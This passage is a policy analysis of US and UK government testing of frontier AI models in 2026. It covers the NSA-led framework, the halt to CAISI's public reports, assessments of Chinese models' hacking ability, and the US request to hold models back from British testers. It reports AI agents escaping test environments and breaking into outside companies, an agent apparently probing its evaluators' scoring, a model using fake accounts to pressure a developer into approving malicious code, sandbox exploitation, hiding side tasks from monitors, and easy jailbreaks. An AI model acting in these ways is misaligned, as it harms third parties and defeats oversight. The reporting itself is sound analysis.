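The order does not mention the US institute. It mentions the institute's parent, NIST, once, where it requires the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary "through" NIST's director when they design the benchmark and the framework. No one from the Commerce Department is on the separate list of people whom the NSA director consults about the threshold.

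This was a demotion for an office that had claimed more than 40 completed evaluations a month earlier. The institute could still run tests under the May agreements, but it was not in charge of the government's main new programme for testing hacking ability. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute that same week, according to Gizmodo.

The order also gave new work to agencies that were poorly equipped to do it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House was proposing to cut another $700 million from its budget. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any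 for the clearinghouse.

### The halt to public reports

A week after the signing, the administration reportedly told the institute to stop publishing. The original report is Amrith Ramkumar's 9 June article in The Wall Street Journal, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) cites it in a footnote.

According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the executive order into effect. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The institute was to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

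The Journal's sources were anonymous. Some said administration officials thought the order was giving a new group work that the institute already did. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Her statement neither confirms nor denies the pause.

The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who oversees the institute, had invited Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage it. If that is right, Cairncross already shared in running the institute when he helped to silence it, and the June decision was less of a hostile takeover than the Journal's description may suggest.

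Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. He supported the NSA's new role and asked that the institute be free to work alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible", to publish. His main example of useful published work was the institute's research on DeepSeek, which he thought helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not mention that Americans also need to know about the weaknesses of American models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains the full letter.

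### How voluntary is voluntary?

In the same month, the government forced Anthropic to switch off its new models, Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5 (PBS, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). Ramkumar told PBS that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company, in effect, that its models were not safe for the public.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the instrument as a letter imposing export controls. Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent rather than to the office that directly oversaw AI testing.

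The promise in Section 3 covers only "this section", so it does not stop the government from using export law or some other power against a model that worries it. A company deciding in July whether to volunteer a model had to consider that officials could use what they learned to shut the model down, and that they might treat the company worse if it stayed away. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the Anthropic case would affect companies' compliance with the order, but it did not predict whether compliance would rise or fall.

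### What the institute still published

The pause did not stop all publication. Between July and September, the institute released assessments of three models, all from Chinese companies.

The first came out on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's report, and covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

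The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop attack software, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models. But it may have been harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open models the institute had tested. The institute warned that this matters little for an open model, since anyone who runs it on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

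Six days later, the US institute published the results of tests it had run with the UK institute on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the institutes reported after the public could use the model but before anyone could download it. They had very little time for testing, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of hacking tests.

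One of these was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The early stages are reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The last is "arbitrary code execution", which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that the UK institute had used on Mythos Preview in April.

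| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The rest comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

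The headline finding, that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models, is well supported. But the most striking result is that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. A little over three months later, a model that anyone would soon be able to download could do it too, though much less reliably. Four closed models had also completed the attack by then, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

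In the British test in April, Claude Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average with the same computing allowance. Kimi K3's average of 17 suggests that it is roughly five months behind the American frontier on this measure. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11, although the US institute had rated it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. That rating combines many kinds of task, so a model can score well on it and still be weak at long attacks like this one.

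The US institute combines scores from different tests on a single scale, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them. Kimi K3's position on the scale is based only on ExploitBench, so it is much less certain than the positions of the other models.

The testers ran the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. So at least some American developers were still giving government testers this access in July, after the executive order and the halt to public reports. The document's joint authorship also shows that the American and British institutes were still testing together.

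But the document does not name those American models. In its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, the institute had published separate scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4. The assessment of GLM-5.2, published only six days before this document, also named two American models, but both were months old. Naming the current models would have shown the public, including would-be thieves, exactly how well each could attack a network without its safeguards.

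The third assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, followed on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute ranked it as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, also ran their own tests. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that contrast, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the results for that model.

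### Did publication survive only for foreign models?

The institute stopped publishing evaluations of particular models during these months. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press summary stating that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad if taken literally, but it is accurate for research on new American models.

The institute had apparently published no detailed report on a new American model since the one on o1, so the halt changed less than it might seem. But the June instruction made not publishing a policy, and the institute could no longer choose to publish such a report.

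The pause also had probably not ended by July, because officials had tied it to the implementation of the executive order, and the agencies did not finish the framework until August. The Chinese assessments look more like an exception that was useful to the administration, which was debating whether to restrict Chinese models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. American companies were increasingly switching to these cheaper models.

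Publishing only about foreign models gives readers a lopsided picture, even if every number is correct. A business can learn from the government that GLM-5.2 blocks too few biology questions, but not how the newest American model did on the same questions when its safeguards were under serious attack. The American pause did not bind the UK institute, which published findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that September.

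### The break-ins of July

In late July, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic reported that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators were scoring them.

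The incidents made the government's testing plans look more urgent, but those plans would not necessarily have caught the problem. The classified benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network. These models could, and their developers were testing them because they already knew the models were good at hacking. The problem was that the models attacked systems nobody had meant them to attack. Alignment evaluations test for that kind of behaviour, but the executive order does not provide for them.

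Timing was also a problem, as it had been with the early versions of Mythos Preview. Developers can approach the government about a model "under development", so officials could in principle see one before an accident of this kind. But the 30 days of access come just before the partners get the model.

### A finished framework that nobody outside could read

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline. The official would not tell Axios what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Rozen reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models.

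The next day, officials went through the framework with companies in staff-level meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions as saying that the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details. Officials also discussed open-source models at the meetings, which Nvidia staff attended, but Axios' sources did not elaborate.

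Outsiders did not know who the "trusted partners" would be, or whether a foreign government could be one. Axios asked the British government several times and got no reply. The question became more pressing for the UK institute in September, when the US asked companies to hold models back from British testers.

Meta, the most conspicuous absentee from the May agreements, was at the August talks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists it among the companies that met officials, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* includes it among those taking part in the process.

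The secrecy gave Meta a reason to join, since companies outside the process could not read the rules the government might use to judge their next models. Meta attended a meeting, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, with Meta or anyone else. Joining the framework would not by itself give the US institute the wider access that the other five companies had promised. By mid-August, Meta was publicly taking part in the talks, with no announced commitment to hand over a model.

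Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. A week later, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it.

The government then released 132 pages surprisingly quickly, but blacked out nearly everything of interest. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that Kratsios and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, also described the framework as a way to decide which models "can be released". The executive order gives nobody that power, but because the framework itself is hidden, outsiders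 can't check whether officials apply more pressure in practice.

Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September about producing documents. But by early November, the administration had declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. A test of advanced hacking may contain methods that the NSA uses, or flaws that nobody has fixed. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them. If they knew the exact threshold, those that wanted to avoid the process could aim to score just below it.

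These reasons apply much less to the framework, which deals with procedure: who gets access, for how long, under what confidentiality rules, and how a company becomes a trusted partner. A foreign hacker would gain very little from knowing this. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official who defended the secrecy to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

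That is a statement of discretion and hardly an argument for keeping the framework unpublished. The administration could have argued more persuasively that companies may speak more openly about a model's weaknesses if their comments stay private, and that officials can quickly revise an unpublished procedure when it fails. But it could have protected the companies' comments and still published the rules.

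### The objections

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the coalition that wanted the framework published included groups on both the left and the right. Stan's own concern is competition, because the companies that had read the rules were the big ones and the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company can't plan a launch around a procedure it has never seen, or tell investors whether its next model is likely to be covered. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft, but this helps only the companies it chose to talk to.

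Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. She offered no evidence that anyone had abused the framework, but the choice of partners is an obvious temptation to do so. A bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems first, and a rejected bank has no public criteria on which to base a complaint.

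The Federation of American Scientists objects to concentrating authority in the NSA, because if the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no qualified outsider would be able to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The security agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

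The proposal seems modest and workable. An extra assessor for every model would take time from an already short window, but the centres could examine the benchmark itself in advance. The proposal would also give NIST back a role in the process, though a smaller one than it had before June.

The NSA's position is also awkward because it is judging the danger of models it may want to use. On 5 June, three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos. It may do both jobs honestly, but secrecy makes it hard for anyone to tell. The memorandum also requires that the systems these agencies adopt be reliable and controllable.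 Checking that they are is the kind of testing for the government's own use that Heidy Khlaaf had expected when Britain renamed its institute.

Other critics object that the order covers too little. AI Now concludes from press leaks that the framework does not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety. The executive order supports this view, because hacking is the only ability that can make a model "covered". The order omits biological and chemical weapons, which Lutnick had included in the institute's duties a year earlier, and any test of whether a model deceives its developer or acts without permission. The institute could still test for these things under its own agreements, but after June the public would be unlikely to hear the results.

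The Congressional Research Service lists further ways the system could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also notes that if testing leaves federal computers holding sensitive details of many companies' best models, along with information on how to use those models to attack networks, the computers become an attractive target for the hackers the order is meant to keep out.

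## September and October 2026: the US asks companies to hold models back from UK testers

In September, a month after the White House finished its unpublished testing framework, Britain did not get early access to one of the strongest American models. By the end of the month, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. It dropped the request in October, apparently after British lobbying.

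### Mythos 5.1, 1 to 9 September

Anthropic released one model in two versions on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and life sciences work, went only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Mythos 5.1 was at first "only available to a set of US organizations", and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

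About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before releasing it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic".

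Anthropic's line about US organisations is about who may use the model, and a government tester is not an ordinary user. Press reports nevertheless quoted it as if it explained the missing test. A restricted launch did not by itself rule out a British test. In June, Anthropic had launched the previous version, Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute still tested that model.

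British testers could have used Fable 5.1 from the day it went on sale, but that would have been a poor substitute for testing it before release. When a user asks it to write attack software or break into a network, its safeguards pass the request to Anthropic's Opus models, so a tester trying to measure its hacking ability would often have been measuring a different model. Testing after launch also comes too late to change the safeguards before the public depends on them, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out.

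Britain still had access to other American models. In the same week, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. OpenAI had placed the model in its "critical" category for hacking ability.

### The request, 22 to 25 September

On 22 September President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 that day, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

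Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's (2026) summary of Politico's account, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*. The head of that office was Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly helped halt the US institute's public reports in June.

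Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. The official explained the request by saying that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that American testers should go first because the developers were "American companies". The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

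Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the US request so far, based on the missing test of Mythos 5.1. It is unknown whether OpenAI agreed, but Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, cites Politico as saying that the companies did not object.

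On 25 September a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, again anonymously. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

### One missed model or two?

The Financial Times story early in the month and Politico's story near its end are both about Mythos 5.1. Some later accounts present the events in the two stories as cause and effect. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's September instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1, and Kommersant gives the events in the same order.

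That can be right only if officials made the request at least three weeks before Politico reported it, because Anthropic had released the model on 1 September. This is quite possible, since the senior official described a standing policy. The British test of GPT-6 Astra in the same week does not rule out such a policy, because the request concerned only who tested first, and American testers may have already finished with Astra. OpenAI had been working with the administration on its releases since before the June dispute over Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

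Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. In its system card for the two models, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those concerns might well have made it more careful about who ran the next round of hacking tests. Pressure from Washington still seems the more likely explanation, because Anthropic was coordinating foreign access to Mythos 5.1 with the US government, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it on the record.

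The evidence that the institute missed a second model is much weaker. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, published on 25 September, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the models launched three days earlier and counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, which would make Opus 5.5 the second model. But neither company had answered Kelly's questions, and Politico's report, as others relayed it, referred only to new models in general. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Sol and Luna may each have gone to the institute on time, late or not at all.

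### The reversal, 11 and 12 October

On Sunday 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, the UK institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear why Google DeepMind was included. The White House may have asked more companies to hold models back than Politico knew about, or The Telegraph may have been describing a general permission.

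The next day, Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its pre-release access to models (Stan, 2026, *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, and gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit involving King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he answered that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

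The US made no matching statement. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters interpreted the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. That may partly explain the change, but the administration has not given its reasons, and Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

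| Claim | Who says so | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access | On the record |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for US tests | A US official and another person, to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg | Well supported, but all unnamed |
| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico | Unnamed sources |
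| The request caused the Mythos 5.1 gap | Later press accounts | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| Anthropic also held back Opus 5.5 | Kelly's reading of the Politico report | Unconfirmed |
| The UK institute will keep its early access | The Telegraph; Narayan | On the record in Britain only |

Narayan's promise concerned future models, and the reports of the reversal do not name one that the institute had received since September. The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's models were still reaching British testers that autumn, though a published result does not by itself show that the testers had the model before customers did. There is less public evidence about Anthropic. In late October, XenoSpectrum described the company and the institute comparing Mythos 5 with newer models, which suggests that they were still talking but does not show when the institute first saw the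 newer models.

### A request that is hard to refuse

The UK institute has always needed the companies' consent to test their models. Since September, it has also needed the US government not to object. This was probably true before, but it hadn't mattered because earlier US administrations wanted the British tests and took part in them.

Formally, Anthropic and OpenAI could have refused the White House, since Politico described a request and the June executive order rules out compulsory licensing under its testing section. But the government's recent actions had given both companies reason to comply. In June it had blocked Anthropic from giving its newest models to any foreign national, a category that includes nearly everyone at a British government laboratory. The same month it asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our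 preferred long term model", but planned a limited rollout anyway. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Britain had much less to bargain with. Its memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not binding. The legal powers that ministers were considering in October would be of little use if the US government had forbidden a company to share a model, because the company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

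The institute offers companies months of skilled attacks on their safeguards for free. That gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to argue for British access when they talk to the White House, though the White House itself has less reason to favor it.

### The case for testing at home first

A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software can probably find them in US government networks too. Until US agencies have tested the model on their own systems and fixed the flaws it finds, anyone else with access could be a route to an attack, even someone at a friendly institution. An American official could also cite the statement from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which tied each government's testing role to the models developed in its own country.

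Theft is also a concern, though it doesn't clearly support the US position. Geoffrey Irving, by then the UK institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model out of a British government laboratory for a few weeks only slightly reduces the risk of theft.

The security argument also applies only to hacking. It doesn't justify delaying a British test of whether a model deceives its developer, unless testers need the same unrestricted version for both tests. The argument gets weaker once the model is on sale. British companies could buy Fable 5.1 from 1 September, so after that date a hold on Mythos 5.1 withheld only the abilities that Fable's safeguards block.

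The main effect on Britain is less time to test. If a company has a near-final model 30 days before launch and both institutes start at once, each has 30 days. If Britain must first wait for a 25-day American review, it has five days, and if the review takes the full 30, Britain can't test the model before release. A short American head start on testing for hacking capabilities would be easy to defend, but an open-ended one could end British pre-release testing without a formal ban.

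### The case for two testers

The benefit of having both institutes test a model depends on how differently they test. If each would catch 60% of the model's serious faults, and their misses are independent, together they would miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and catch 84%. If they use the same methods and so miss the same faults, the second test adds nothing.

Of the British and American institutes, only the British one is publicly known to test for sabotage by the model itself. This difference is enough to make the benefit large.

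When the UK institute evaluated Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, XenoSpectrum reports. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had noticed they were being evaluated. A developer testing alone could easily have settled on improved training, the more comfortable explanation.

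The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found it much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task. But it was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at carrying out side tasks unnoticed, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. An outside tester had caught it using a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to access, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. These findings made an independent assessment of its behaviour more valuable than usual, and the UK institute had the most published experience of any government tester in providing one.

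A second tester takes up company staff time before a launch and creates one more place from which details could leak. Despite these problems, the two countries' tests could still run at the same time. American agencies could spend the first weeks checking their networks while the UK institute tested the model for deception and sabotage, and the two could share results as they did in 2024.

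## Since late September 2026: a company pact, a third US name and the latest tests

On 29 September 2026, President Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. His staff had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, and that request was still in force. Six companies signed a voluntary safety pact with him that day, and he ordered the government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

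### The accord of 29 September

The pact is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

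They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls. The first is the developer's own monitoring, which should catch, for example, a model in a hacking test that starts probing an uninvolved company's servers. The second is a separate internal team that checks that the monitoring works and that faults get repaired. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the problems get fixed.

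The example resembles incidents that AI companies had already reported. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord therefore includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the promises. Trump called them "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The pact's text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the pact as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

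The first two layers depend on managers listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An external auditor and a board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but only if someone had passed the warnings on to them.

Outside opinion was divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the pact "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato usually prefers self-regulation, so its reservations are more informative than its approval. Alex Pascal, head of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers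 would reduce the risks.

### Where government testing fits

None of the four layers involves the government. The third comes closest to government testing, but the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working, not what a model can do. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its biological weapons tests and acted on the results without putting any questions to the model. The government testers who examined Claude Opus 4 ran their own tests.

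TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* points out that companies also appear free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings private. A developer could presumably name the US or UK institute as its evaluator, since the accord does not exclude public bodies. The US institute could also help indirectly, because its duties include making agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. But the US institute would need the companies' agreement for either role.

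Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection in general. Minutes after announcing a document that calls for it, he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

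The signatories differ from the companies that had agreed to government tests in May. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with announced testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign.

The accord does cover the "alignment" of models, which the US institute's duties leave out. Companies are to monitor it, along with risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, during training and deployment. So the administration accepts that a model's own behaviour can be a safety problem, but has left the companies to check it, with help from auditors they choose.

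### From "artificial" to "super"

Trump signed the renaming order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), a few hours after the lunch. Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence", or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites and reports. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

Under the order, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The term therefore covers ordinary software as well as frontier models, which can easily mislead because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

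Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the name change as part of an effort by politicians and executives to counter public hostility to AI and data centres. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

By the next afternoon, NIST had changed the title of its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page still linked to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The testing institute became CAISSI at about the same time. It was still called CAISI when it assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in mid-September, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. The timing strongly suggests that the order prompted the change.

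CAISSI's duties barely changed. The table compares the list of duties that the commerce secretary issued in June 2025 with the one on CAISSI's website in late November 2026.

| Duty | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Measure and improve the security of AI systems; help industry write voluntary standards | The same, for "SI systems" |
| Testing | Voluntary agreements; unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable" risks such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons | The same, with the same three examples |
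| Competition | Compare American and adversary systems; track the use of foreign ones | The same |
| Foreign systems | Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign influence | The same, still only for adversaries' systems |
| Other agencies | Work with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | The same five |
| Dealings abroad | Oppose burdensome foreign rules; secure American dominance of standards | The same |

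The second renaming therefore changed much less than the first, which came with a narrower list of risks. The list also did not change in response to a year and a half of events. It still specifies "unclassified" evaluations, although the agreements announced in May support classified ones. The duties do not include testing before release or examining American models for unauthorised behaviour, even after the July break-ins.

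### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members.

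The Force is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The announcement did not transfer the testing agreements from the Commerce Department. But the Force's role overlaps with that of CAISSI, which describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A company with a worrying model now has to decide whether to contact CAISSI, a small office at a standards agency, or the Force, which includes the vice president.

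The Force gives Clayton authority over the wider policy but, as far as anyone has announced, it is not the evaluation centre under his office that officials had fought over in May. On 9 October the Force told developers to report security incidents, and three days later Reuters reported that officials from the testing institute were to move to the White House.

Responsibility for American testing is therefore split. CAISSI holds the general agreements with developers, while the June executive order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered". The NSA belongs to the Defense Department but is also one of the agencies that Clayton oversees. He is well placed to settle disagreements between CAISSI and the NSA, and would probably do so with security in mind.

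The intelligence agencies' expertise could improve the tests, but the arrangement is less promising for publication. An intelligence chief is used to secrecy and has little reason to reverse the June decision to halt the institute's public reports. The future of alignment testing is harder to predict. The incidents that alarmed Washington came from models acting without permission, so the Force might well take an interest in that behaviour, but none of its announced tasks requires it to.

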